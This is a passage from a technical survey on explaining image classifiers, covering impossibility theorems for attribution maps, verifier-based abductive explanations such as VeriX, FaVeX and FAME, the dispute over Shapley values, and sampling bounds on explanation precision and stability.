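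1 − (1 − cᵈ)ⁿ, where d is the number of pixels.

The paper's example uses about 20,000 evaluations for ten pixels. Its formula gives a sensitivity of about 88% for that number, which corresponds to c = 0.4. Reaching 90% takes about 22,000 evaluations. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

The formula also has a gap. It counts the whole cube around the peak, but if the peak is at a corner of the box, only half the cube's width lies inside in each direction. For ten pixels, that leaves 1/1,024 of its volume. In the worst case, 20,000 runs would then have a sensitivity of about 0.2%. With c = 0.4, the number of runs needed for 90% sensitivity is as follows:

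| Pixels changed together | Whole cube inside the box | Peak at a corner, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 5 | 224 | about 7,200 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 22 million |
| 20 | about 210 million | about 220 trillion |

Direct evaluation is therefore practical for a few pixels, or for a few regions that each change as a unit, but not for every combination of pixels in an image.

The Lipschitz assumption is necessary because, without it, the target might be reachable only inside a spike too narrow for the sample to hit. With one pixel and a spike covering a millionth of its range, 20,000 random runs would find the spike only about 2% of the time. The user also needs a value for L, which ordinary training doesn't provide. The same assumption would not fix the attribution maps, since all three functions in the earlier table have slopes between −1 and 1 and still have identical attributions.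 Sampling bounds that make no assumption about the model's slope can only limit how probable an outcome is, not establish whether any setting can produce it.

### Advice that points the right way and changes smoothly

Someone rejected by an automated system may want recourse, meaning a change they can make to get a better decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) calls an attribution method recourse sensitive if its scores point towards a change that works whenever one is within the user's reach. It calls a method robust if its scores vary continuously with the input, a mild form of stability meant to give similar people similar advice. The paper proves that, for a broad range of user goals, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

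The function f(x) = x² shows the conflict. Suppose the user can move x by at most 1 and wants to raise f by at least 0.5. Moving right by 1 adds 2x + 1 to f, which is enough if x ≥ −0.25. Moving left by 1 adds 1 − 2x, which is enough if x ≤ 0.25. The attribution must be negative below −0.25, because only a move to the left works, and positive above 0.25, because only a move to the right works. A continuous attribution has to pass through 0 somewhere in between. Either direction would work at that point, but an attribution of 0 doesn't indicate one. For example, SmoothGrad gives 2x, which fails at x = 0.

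Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a system that accepts a profile picture only if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of 0, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative score, and LIME with hand-drawn regions gave every pixel a large positive score. None of these maps helped, because brightening or darkening the whole picture evenly doesn't change the contrast, while darkening only the background would have got the picture accepted.

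This theorem doesn't rely on linearity or the completeness axiom, so it also applies to the gradient. It covers counterfactual explanations too, which show the user an altered input that would receive a better decision. The nearest such input always provides recourse if the user can reach it, but it can change abruptly when the original input changes slightly. At the centre of a circular rejection region, for example, all points on the boundary are equally near, so a tiny step in any direction determines which one is nearest.

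The conflict disappears if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The nearest acceptable input is then unique and moves smoothly as the original input changes. Few image classifiers are likely to be that simple. Showing several options is more practical. The advice "make the background darker or lighter" would help the owner of the rejected picture, even though no single heat map can express it. The theorem is therefore less serious for recourse than it first appears, since it rules out giving everyone exactly one smoothly changing piece of advice.

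### Adding up to the output while describing the local slope

Srinivas and Fleuret found a related conflict in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019). A network with rectified linear units is piecewise linear, so it follows a single linear formula within each region of its input space. They require a map to depend only on that formula, and therefore to stay the same throughout the region. They also require the map and the image together to determine the output, which is a weaker condition than the completeness axiom. No map can always meet both requirements, because a linear formula for d pixels has d weights and a bias, while a map has only d scores.

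They illustrate the problem with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (10, 6) at (4, 4), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The first pixel has three times the effect of the second at all three points, but its score is higher at the first point, equal at the second and lower at the third. This happens because, as the image gets closer to (1, 1), a larger share of the path from the baseline lies in the region where the second pixel has more effect.

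The scores (2.5, 3.5) correctly describe how the output grew from the baseline, but anyone who uses them to predict the effect of small changes in the image will draw the wrong conclusion.

Srinivas and Fleuret's way out is to score the network's biases as well as its pixels. For a network with rectified linear units,

f(x) = Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ,

where the second sum runs over all the biases. For instance, we can write the saturated function min(1, x) as a − max(0, b − x), with a = b = 1. At x = 2 the gradient for the input is 0, and the formula assigns the entire output of 1 to the bias a. Together, the input gradients and bias terms satisfy both requirements. But most users want a picture, and the authors' FullGrad method makes one by taking absolute values, rescaling the terms and adding them up. The resulting heat map is only an approximation and doesn't inherit the exact result.

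### Correlated features and retraining

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, an unreviewed preprint, three independent researchers (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) claim that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They call a ranking "stable" if it stays the same when the model is retrained with a different random seed, and "complete" if it puts every pair of features in order, which is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

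If x₂ is always a copy of x₁ in the training data, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ are equally accurate, and different seeds may produce either one. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it can't stay the same across both. The preprint's remedy is to average SHAP importance over at least 25 trained models and report interchangeable features as tied.

Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also checked the theorems with the proof assistant Lean, which is good evidence that the theorems follow from the stated axioms but doesn't show that the axioms for particular kinds of model describe real training. Their preprint misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both, which is why the theorem applies to them.

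The core argument is sound, but it concerns feature importance across a dataset and across repeated training runs. An engineer explaining a single deployed network doesn't need the ranking to stay the same after retraining. If the new network uses x₂ where the old one used x₁, a faithful map should change. The result matters more to someone who treats one network's map as a finding about the data.

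## Proving an explanation from the network's weights

The impossibility theorems limit what users can infer from scores, but users can instead ask for a set of pixels that provably determines the prediction. Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev, Guy Katz, Shahaf Bassan and other researchers in formal explainability hold that an explanation should be a theorem about the network. The proof uses the network's weights and covers every image in a stated domain, including images nobody has sampled.

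### Abductive explanations

The idea goes back to *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018). An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient subset of an image's pixels. Fixing these pixels keeps the predicted class the same for every image in a set Ω of permitted images, and leaving out any one of them breaks this guarantee. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a minimum explanation, which has the fewest pixels of any sufficient subset. For example, suppose pixels range from 0 to 1 and a classifier reports "object" when max(x₁, min(x₂, x₃)) exceeds ½. For the all-white image (1, 1, 1), the sets {1} and {2, 3} are both minimal, but only {1} is minimum.

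The theorem covers only inputs in the domain Ω, so the choice of Ω can change the explanation. Some work lets the unselected pixels take any value. Most work on image networks uses distance-restricted explanations, in which each unselected pixel may move by at most ε from its original value. With ε = 0.3 in the example, no pixel can fall below 0.7, so the prediction can't change and the explanation is the empty set.

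### Freeing one pixel at a time

The deletion algorithm finds a minimal explanation with the help of a verifier, a program that either proves that the class cannot change or returns an image for which it does:

1. Start with every pixel fixed at its original value.
2. Take the next pixel and check whether the class can change when this pixel and all the pixels freed so far vary within the domain.
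3. If the class cannot change, free the pixel. If it can, keep the pixel fixed.
4. Continue until every pixel has had one turn.

The algorithm needs to test each pixel only once, because if freeing a pixel early on allows the class to change, freeing it later, when more pixels are free, will too. This takes one verifier call per pixel: 784 for a 28 × 28 digit, 1,024 for a 32 × 32 photograph whose colour channels vary together, and 50,176 for a 224 × 224 photograph.

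The result depends on the order in which the pixels are tested. In the three-pixel example with the full range of values, pixel 1 can be freed if it is tested first, because pixels 2 and 3 still keep the score up. Neither of those can then be freed, so the result is {2, 3}. Testing pixels 2 and 3 first frees both and leaves {1}.

Each call can take a lot of computation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the kind of proof that takes the least, using a small network whose input is (0, 1, 1). One hidden unit computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃. If pixels 2 and 3 stay fixed and pixel 1 varies from 0 to 1, this unit's value lies between 3 and 5. Propagating such ranges through the whole network gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, so pixels 2 and 3 are sufficient for class 2.

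In larger networks the computed ranges become wider than the true ones, so an overlap is inconclusive. An exact verifier resolves this by splitting the problem into cases according to whether each rectified linear unit (ReLU) is on or off. Twenty units can produce about a million cases, and the number doubles with each further unit. In practice, verifiers rule out many cases at once and stop at a time limit. If time runs out, the algorithm keeps the pixel, so the final set is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

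### Why nobody can promise the smallest explanation

Allowing a few exceptions makes smaller explanations possible. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) calls a set of pixels δ-relevant if the predicted class stays the same with probability at least δ when the other pixels are set to black or white at random. This probability is the set's precision for the predicted class, with a uniform fill-in distribution.

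Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, proved that deciding whether such a set of at most k pixels exists is complete for the class NP^PP. "NP" corresponds to searching for the right set and "PP" to checking it. Checking requires knowing what share of all possible fillings preserve the class, and 700 hidden pixels have 2⁷⁰⁰ fillings. Random sampling makes checking easier if the algorithm only has to distinguish a precision of at least δ from one of at most δ − γ, but the search remains hard.

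Finding a set close to the smallest is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α > 0, even when the precision only has to be checked approximately. Returning the whole image already gives a set within a factor of d, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better factor in the worst case.

A constructed classifier shows why. Take a logical formula with 100 yes-or-no variables. No known algorithm can always decide quickly whether some setting makes such a formula true. Give each variable a "yes" block and a "no" block of 20 pixels each, and add a million extra pixels. The classifier reports "object" in two cases:

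- For every variable exactly one of its two blocks is entirely white, and the setting this spells out makes the formula true.
- All the extra pixels are white.

The task is to explain the all-white image with a precision of at least 0.9. If some setting of the variables makes the formula true, keeping the matching block for each variable is enough. That takes 2,000 pixels, and the precision exceeds 0.999 because a random block is almost never all white. If no setting works, only the second case can produce "object". Hiding even one extra pixel then lowers the precision to ½, so the explanation needs all million of them. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 400 of the smallest set would return at most 800,000 pixels if some setting works and at least a million if none does, so it would determine whether the formula can be made true.

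Trained networks may be easier than this classifier, but that can't be assumed in advance. The theorem also does not rule out slow algorithms. In *Towards Formal XAI* (2022), Bassan and Katz compute minimal explanations that provably approximate the smallest one, using verifier calls that can take exponential time. Any pixel that can change the class by itself must belong to every sufficient subset, so the number of such pixels gives one lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation. Bassan and Katz also group pixels into bundles, which makes the results easier to read and can reduce the computation.

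### What verifiers have managed on images

VeriX applied the deletion algorithm to image networks one pixel at a time, and its successor VeriX+ tests whole batches by binary search. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, reimplemented both strategies with a common verifier. On traffic signs, with a network of 100 ReLUs, the sequential method took 688 seconds per image and binary search took 477. Their algorithm, FaVeX, took 30 seconds and kept the same average of 287 pixels. It reuses case splits from earlier verifier calls and starts each search for a counterexample from the previous near miss. It also stops testing batches once batching no longer saves time.

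Time limits cause a second problem on large networks. With a limit of 60 seconds per call, the standard algorithm spent about seven hours on each CIFAR-10 image and never found a counterexample. It proved that the final set was sufficient, but didn't show that a single pixel in it was necessary. De Palma and colleagues therefore sort pixels into three groups: those proven free, those where the verifier finds a counterexample, and unknowns where it runs out of time. They let the unknown pixels vary during later searches, which makes counterexamples easier to find. These are FaVeX's results, using the standard definition for the first two networks and the three-group definition for the rest:

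| Network | Images | ReLUs | Largest change per pixel | Pixels kept | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Digits | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Fully connected | Digits | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| 3-layer convolutional | Digits | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| 7-layer convolutional | Digits | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |
| 7-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | about 230,000 | 16/255 | 733 | 109 minutes |

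The seven-layer network, with 17.2 million parameters, appears to be the largest image network with a verified explanation so far. Its averages cover only three images per dataset, and its developers had trained it specifically to be easy to verify. On digits, the explanations kept an average of 457 pixels. The verifier found counterexamples for 207 of these and could not decide 249. If the undecided pixels were harmless, the 207 would form a minimal explanation by themselves.

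Bassan and colleagues instead shrink the network. They merge hidden units that behave alike and widen the output ranges to cover the error, so any set that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. In a simplified version of their example, a network with three hidden units merged still separates the two classes when pixels 2 and 3 are fixed, with output ranges of 12–28 and 31–59. If only pixel 3 is fixed, the ranges widen to 4–28 and 17–59 and overlap. Splitting one unit off again narrows them to 8–22 and 37–55, which proves that pixel 3 alone is sufficient. Their method cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on digits and from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds on CIFAR-10.

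They also checked two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, which choose pixels by sampling. At most 25% of the resulting sets were sufficient on digits, and at most 3% on CIFAR-10. Neither method is reliable enough for someone who needs certainty, but Anchors aims only for high precision, which a set can have without being sufficient.

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, frees many pixels in one step. Testing each pixel separately would not justify this, because two pixels can each be safe to free alone but not together. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are both white pixels with value 1, min(1, x₁ + x₂) stays at 1 when either is freed, but can fall to 0 when both are. FAME instead computes a linear bound on how much each freed pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead over each rival class, and frees pixels as long as the total reduction stays within every lead. Suppose the leads over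 two rivals are 10 and 20, and three pixels could reduce them by at most (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). Freeing the first and third pixels reduces the leads by at most (5, 11), which is safe. Adding the second pixel would raise the bound for the first lead to 12, which exceeds 10, so the second pixel stays fixed.

FAME followed by VeriX+ gave smaller explanations than VeriX+ alone on three of four small networks, and it was faster on all four. On ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with two residual blocks, exact methods ran out of time or memory. One round of FAME freed only about five of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds with tighter bounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. The paper reports only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, even though its last step can only free more. The explanations therefore kept somewhere between 548 and 783 pixels, and they were not proven minimal.

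*Don't Lie to Me!*, by Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, introduces EVA, which uses verified bounds to compute an ordinary attribution map. EVA bounds how far a rival class's score could rise above the predicted class's when every pixel varies, then repeats this with one region fixed. The region's attribution score is the drop in the bound. EVA is fast because it doesn't search for a minimal set, taking 1.3 seconds for 500 digit images and 12.7 seconds for 500 CIFAR-10 images. Each bound covers every permitted change, but the difference between two upper bounds doesn't bound the true difference, so the attribution scores have a weaker guarantee than the bounds. For ImageNet, Fel and colleagues estimated the ranges of an intermediate layer by sampling, so those results have no guarantee.

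### The dispute over Shapley values

Marques-Silva and others in this school argue that Shapley values can mislead because an irrelevant feature may outrank a relevant one. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. A classifier of four black-or-white pixels is enough to show the problem. It has 16 possible images:

| Pixels 1 to 3 | Pixel 4 | Output | Number of images |
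|---|---|---|---|
| All white | White | 1 ("object") | 1 |
| At least one black | White | 0 | 7 |
| Any | Black | 1 ("object") | 8 |

For the all-white image, the only abductive explanation is {1, 2, 3}. Pixel 4 is irrelevant because keeping it white never helps guarantee the class. But if hidden pixels are black or white with equal probability, the Shapley value is 15/64 for each of the first three pixels and −17/64 for pixel 4. A heat map that shows only the size of each score would make pixel 4 the brightest. Keeping only that pixel would give a precision of 1/8 for the predicted class, lower than the 9/16 from keeping no pixels.

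Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the negative sign is correct. If pixel 4 were black, the classifier would output "object" whatever the other pixels were, so the pixel being white counts against that prediction. On this view, pixel 4 is irrelevant only in the technical sense that no minimal sufficient subset contains it. The reply seems mathematically right, but it doesn't help users whose software hides the sign or who take a high rank to mean a pixel supports the class.

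The conflict also depends on the choice of v. If v(S) is 1 when S is sufficient and 0 otherwise, the first three pixels receive ⅓ each and pixel 4 receives 0. Irrelevant pixels always score 0 under this definition, since adding one never makes an insufficient set sufficient. However, evaluating v even once requires a verifier. Deciding whether a feature is relevant can also be hard. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) shows that this can be done in polynomial time for decision trees, but for neural networks it shows only that the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP.

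### Large explanations over small domains

A user may learn little from the theorem even when it is true. For the seven-layer network on digits, the explanation covers 58% of the image, partly because pixels the verifier can't resolve stay in. Tighter bounds would remove some of these pixels, but the domain is a bigger limitation. With a maximum change of 0.25, a black background pixel can rise only to 0.25 and a white stroke can fall only to 0.75, so the digit remains legible even if every pixel varies. The guarantee covers slight changes to the unselected pixels and doesn't establish that the selected ones would be enough if the rest were hidden.

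Distance-restricted explanations also shrink as networks become more robust. If no permitted change can alter the class, the explanation is empty. This correctly describes the network's robustness, but a doctor can't learn from it which part of a scan led to the diagnosis. These explanations are most informative when the permitted changes are slightly larger than those the network can withstand. De Palma and colleagues, for example, allowed changes of 0.25 when they explained convolutional digit networks trained to withstand changes of 0.2.

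Letting hidden pixels take any value avoids the empty explanation but allows images that no camera would produce. It also allows a second animal in the background. If a cat pasted beside a dog would make the classifier report "cat", a sufficient subset for "dog" has to include enough background to leave no room for the cat. Drawing the hidden pixels from a realistic distribution addresses this, but it gives a probability instead of a proof for every image.

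### One explanation among many

A prediction can have a huge number of abductive explanations. If a classifier reports "object" whenever at least 10 of 20 pixels are white, an all-white image has 184,756 of them, and the one the deletion algorithm returns depends on the order in which it tests the pixels. For the 20-ReLU network on traffic signs, De Palma and colleagues found that explanations averaged 737 pixels with VeriX's order and 352 with their own. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which the explanation is supposed to show.

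This is a serious limitation for auditing. Suppose a horse classifier accepts either the horse or the source tag as evidence. An explanation that contains only the horse is correct, but an engineer would be wrong to conclude from it that the classifier ignores the tag. Each pixel in a minimal set is necessary only when the pixels outside the set can vary.

Running time is still the most common objection. Wäldchen and colleagues cite the exponential running time of formal methods as a reason for developing Merlin-Arthur classifiers. Researchers have made substantial progress since then, but largely because they stopped requiring proof that an explanation is minimal. De Palma and colleagues report that others had computed optimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs, and they describe their own largest networks as small compared with those in many real applications. They tested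 only feedforward ReLU networks, and they expect that extending the work to other architectures will first require better verifiers.

All of these methods also need the weights, so a customer who can only submit images to a company's classifier has to rely on guarantees from queries alone. An engineer who has the weights and already suspects a particular region can avoid most of the computation. Checking whether changes to the corner with the source tag could alter this prediction takes one verifier call instead of hundreds, and the result doesn't depend on the order of the pixels.

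## Bounding explanation quality for any classifier by querying it

A customer without access to a classifier's weights can still test an explanation by querying the classifier. The customer keeps the marked pixels, replaces the others at random, submits the result and notes whether the predicted class stays the same. After a few hundred such queries, a standard inequality from probability theory bounds the explanation's precision for any classifier. In this section, precision means the probability that the predicted class stays the same under these random replacements.

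### Why assume nothing about the classifier

A formal proof needs the weights and a verifier that supports the network's architecture, and an outside auditor may have neither. The auditor can still compute a sampling bound, which needs only queries to the classifier. If the company being audited replaces its convolutional network with a transformer, the auditor can run the same queries again.

Assumptions about the model may also not hold. Some efficient methods for computing abductive explanations assume that the classifier is monotonic, meaning that once some pixels are enough for a class, showing more of the image never changes the classification. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives a counterexample from a 50-layer network. The network classified both a whole photograph and a small set of its pixels as "ladybug".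 Revealing 10 or 20 more pixels (the paper gives both numbers) changed the classification to "eft", a young newt.

People can also build classifiers whose attribution maps mislead. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) lists model manipulation among the known threats to these maps. So an auditor has good reason to prefer a bound that doesn't depend on the developer's description of the model.

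Restricting the model, however, can allow much stronger guarantees. A decision tree checks one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. If the hidden features are independent, the precision of any subset is a sum over the leaves, so a program can calculate it exactly. For large trees, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports provably precise explanations that usually contain five to nine features. Anchors, a sampling method discussed below, often included features that the tree never checked for the input being explained.

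*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) reports a similar benefit for binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. On six pairs of handwritten digits, allowing a 1% error shortened the average explanation from 19–30 features to 9–13, but the search took roughly 60 to 680 times as long.

Some questions can't be answered without an assumption about the model. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) considers how to explain the best possible model of the data, which nobody has trained. It constructs a set of explanations that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The version without prior beliefs about the model assumes that the model class includes the true relationship and is simple enough for the training error to approach the real error across the whole class. These assumptions may be reasonable for a scientist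 studying data with a simple model, but they are hard to justify for a large image network.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can interpret directly, instead of explanations added to a black box. Her argument is strong for a hospital that is still choosing a model, because an interpretable model's explanation is its own calculation and nobody has to estimate how faithful it is. But the argument doesn't help someone assess a classifier already in use, and a decision tree that checks individual pixels would be bad at recognising dogs.

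### Estimating the precision of one subset

Fix an image, a subset of its pixels and a fill-in distribution. Draw n fill-ins independently, and let Xᵢ be 1 if the classifier gives the i-th altered image the same class as the original and 0 if it doesn't. Each Xᵢ equals 1 with probability p, the precision. The estimate p̂ is the average of the Xᵢ. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often it can be far from p:

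P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The proof starts from Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative random quantity reaches t with probability at most its mean divided by t. Applied to exp(s Σ(Xᵢ − p)) for any s > 0, it gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε) × (E[exp(s(X − p))])ⁿ.

For any variable between 0 and 1 with mean p, the expectation on the right is at most exp(s²/8). The bound is therefore exp(n(s²/8 − sε)), and its minimum, at s = 4ε, is exp(−2nε²). Underestimates obey the same bound, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2. The proof assumes only that the classifier either keeps the class or changes it, so the bound holds for any classifier.

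Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality equal to δ gives the number of queries:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.05, the auditor needs 738 queries. If the class stays the same in 690 of them, the estimate is 0.935, and the auditor can report with 95% confidence that the precision lies between 0.885 and 0.985. The number of queries needed is the same whether the subset leaves ten pixels hidden or 700. Tightening the estimate by reducing ε to 0.01 raises the number to 18,445, while increasing the confidence to 99.9% by reducing δ to 0.001 raises it only to 1,521.

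The bound holds only if the company does not change the classifier between queries, and only for the fill-in distribution that the auditor chose. The auditor must also choose the subset before drawing the fill-ins. Suppose a program tests 1,000 subsets, each with a true precision of 0.5, using 738 queries per subset, and reports the one with the highest measured precision. If the errors are independent, that subset will typically appear to have a precision of about 0.56, which is outside the bound's margin of 0.05.

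A union bound corrects for this by adding up the failure probabilities of all the candidates. With 1,000 of them, we need 1,000 × 2 exp(−2nε²) ≤ δ, so n rises to about 2,120. The candidates can share these fill-ins, but each needs its own queries, about 2.1 million in total. Picking a subset by any method and then testing only that one on 738 fresh fill-ins takes far fewer queries.

### Exceptions that sampling misses

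A precision between 0.885 and 0.985 leaves room for many exceptions. To show that exceptions are very rare, the auditor can use a bound for the case in which none appears. If a random fill-in changes the class with probability q, then n queries all keep the class with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This is at most δ when

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − q).

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use the same formula to test whether an explanation survives the addition of more features. For δ = 0.05, it gives these numbers:

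| Probability of an exception | Queries for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Three million queries for one subset of one image take more than eight hours at 100 images a second. A company testing its own network might accept that, but a customer who pays for each query probably wouldn't.

A practical number of samples cannot prove that a subset of pixels is sufficient, because sufficiency allows no exceptions. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that, without assumptions about the classifier, even checking sufficiency can take exponentially many queries. If 100 hidden pixels are each black or white, there are about 10³⁰ ways to fill them in. If a classifier changes its answer for only one of these fillings, the auditor must try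 that one to distinguish it from a classifier that never changes its answer.

Such exceptions don't require a much larger model. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) study circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. For any such circuit with n binary inputs and a permitted depth of at least two, allowing one more gate makes 2ⁿ alternative circuits possible, each of which differs from the original on a different input. One labelled example can rule out at most one alternative, so certifying the original's exact behaviour takes all 2ⁿ examples. They prove a similar exponential bound for a simplified transformer with one extra attention head and six extra coordinates.

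Querying can support claims about an average for any classifier, but even a 1% error rate over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs allows about 10²⁸ errors. A claim about every filling therefore needs the classifier's weights, an assumption such as the bounded slope in Bilodeau and colleagues' test, or a set of fillings small enough to try in full.

### Finding a small subset to test

The whole image has a precision of 1 but explains nothing, so a useful subset must also be small. Sampling can check a subset's precision but doesn't find a small subset. Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, searches for one greedily, repeatedly adding the feature that most improves the estimated precision until it is high enough. For an image, the result might be three patches that keep the class at "dog" in 95% of samples. This explanation has a clearer scope than one from LIME because it applies whenever those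 patches are present, whereas LIME's weights don't show how far from the original image they hold.

A greedy search can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier uses only two of 100 black-or-white pixels and outputs "object" when they match. If the pixels that aren't kept are filled in uniformly at random, keeping either of the two leaves the precision at ½, the same as keeping an irrelevant pixel. The search therefore has no basis for choosing between pixels until it happens to pick one of the two. If it breaks ties at random, it keeps about 35 pixels on average, although two are enough. Blanc and colleagues note that for some classifiers, the smallest explanations average two features, but Anchors returns a set whose size grows in proportion to the total number of features.

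Their own algorithm looks for the pixel that, when fixed, makes the class most stable under noise. In the example, if each pixel has a 10% chance of being redrawn at random, the class changes 9.5% of the time. Fixing an irrelevant pixel leaves that figure unchanged, while fixing one of the pair lowers it to 5%, and then fixing the other lowers it to 0. The algorithm therefore finds the two pixels immediately.

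In general, these choices follow one path through a decision tree that approximates the classifier. The full tree may be far too large to build, but a tree with a million leaves can have paths only 20 steps long. Finally, the algorithm samples fill-ins to check the set's precision and returns nothing if the set fails the check.

Blanc and colleagues prove that for at least a fraction 1 − δ of all possible images, the algorithm returns a set with precision of at least 1 − ε. The set's size is at most polynomial in C, 1/ε and 1/δ, where C is the average size of the smallest sufficient subset over all images. The number of queries is polynomial in these quantities and the number of pixels. This doesn't contradict Wäldchen and colleagues' hardness theorem, because the algorithm may fail on some images, and the size bound depends on the average C rather than the size of the smallest set for the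 given image.

The bound on size is too weak to be useful for photographs. If C is 300, even a bound of C² would allow 90,000 pixels, more than the 50,176 in a 224 × 224 image, and the dependence on 1/ε and 1/δ makes it weaker still. The theorem also treats all binary images as equally likely, and almost all of them are noise. Legible digits are such a small fraction of the 2⁷⁸⁴ black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels that failing on every one of them would add almost nothing to the failure probability that δ limits. The final sampling check still works on a digit, so a user can trust the precision of any set the algorithm returns, for uniformly random fill-ins, but has no assurance that the set will be small.

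Practical searches therefore rely on heuristics. Kelly and Chockler's program looks for a minimal set of pixels for which the classifier still returns the same class when all other pixels are set to a masking value. It only needs to query the classifier, and it took an average of six seconds per image to compute all the paper's types of explanation for a 50-layer network. But getting the same class with one masking value is a weak test. For a photograph of a washbasin, the classifier returned the same class from the selected pixels with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image. Testing the selected pixels with 738 random replacements for the other pixels would show how often the class stays the same when the masking value isn't used.

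### Adding more of the image

We can also ask whether the prediction for a subset stays the same when we reveal a little more of the original image. In the ladybug example, it changed to "eft". *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives a similar example. A vision transformer classified an image as "goldfish" with 96% probability when given only the quarter of the image that SHAP ranked highest. Revealing one more 28 × 28 pixel patch changed the prediction to "axolotl".

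Their remedy replaces the classifier h with a smoothed classifier f. To compute f, they make many copies of the image in which each patch survives with probability λ and otherwise becomes zero, then average h's class probabilities over the copies. Revealing an extra patch can affect only the copies in which that patch survives, so it changes each class probability by at most λ. After r extra patches, the leading class has lost at most rλ and the runner-up has gained at most rλ. The prediction therefore holds for every choice of extra patches up to the number

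r = (probability of leading class − probability of runner-up) / (2λ).

For example, a lead of 0.8 with λ = ¼ gives r = 1.6, so the guarantee covers any one extra patch. A lead can't exceed 1, so certifying even one patch requires λ ≤ ½. The classifier h then has to classify images that are missing at least half of their patches on average.

This guarantee covers every permitted addition, works for any h and requires only queries. The method avoids the obstacle described earlier by changing the classifier. The guarantee therefore applies to the smoothed classifier f, and an auditor can't use it to determine how stable the company's original classifier is. Smoothing also reduces accuracy. Xue and colleagues described this loss as small in 2023, but Jin and colleagues, including Xue and Wong, later described the trade-off as severe.

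Jin and colleagues' method leaves the classifier unaltered but gives no worst-case guarantee. It estimates a stability rate, which is the fraction of all possible additions of at most r features that leave the prediction unchanged. The estimate comes from sampling these additions at random and applying Hoeffding's inequality, as for precision. An earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* gives the example of an image of a cardoon, a thistle-like plant, with up to four patches added. With ε = δ = 0.1, the method needs 150 samples. The prediction stayed the same in 96.7% of them, so with 90% confidence the true rate is at least 86.7%.

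Most of the sampled additions are close to the maximum size, so the stability rate can hide failures for smaller ones. Suppose an explanation keeps 16 of an image's 64 patches. There are 213,053 ways to add up to four of the remaining 48, and 91% of them add exactly four. If all 48 single-patch additions changed the class and no larger addition did, the stability rate would still be 99.98%, even though the explanation would fail as soon as a user revealed any one patch. The earlier draft mentions a stricter alternative that seems better for an audit, which measures the rate separately for each number of added patches and reports the lowest.

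In this example, the auditor could also try all 213,053 additions, which would settle the question with certainty for any deterministic classifier. With up to ten extra patches, there are about 8.7 billion additions, so the auditor has to sample. If none of 59 samples changes the class, the formula from the table shows with 95% confidence that at most 5% of additions do. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying "hard stability", but some additions could still change the class.

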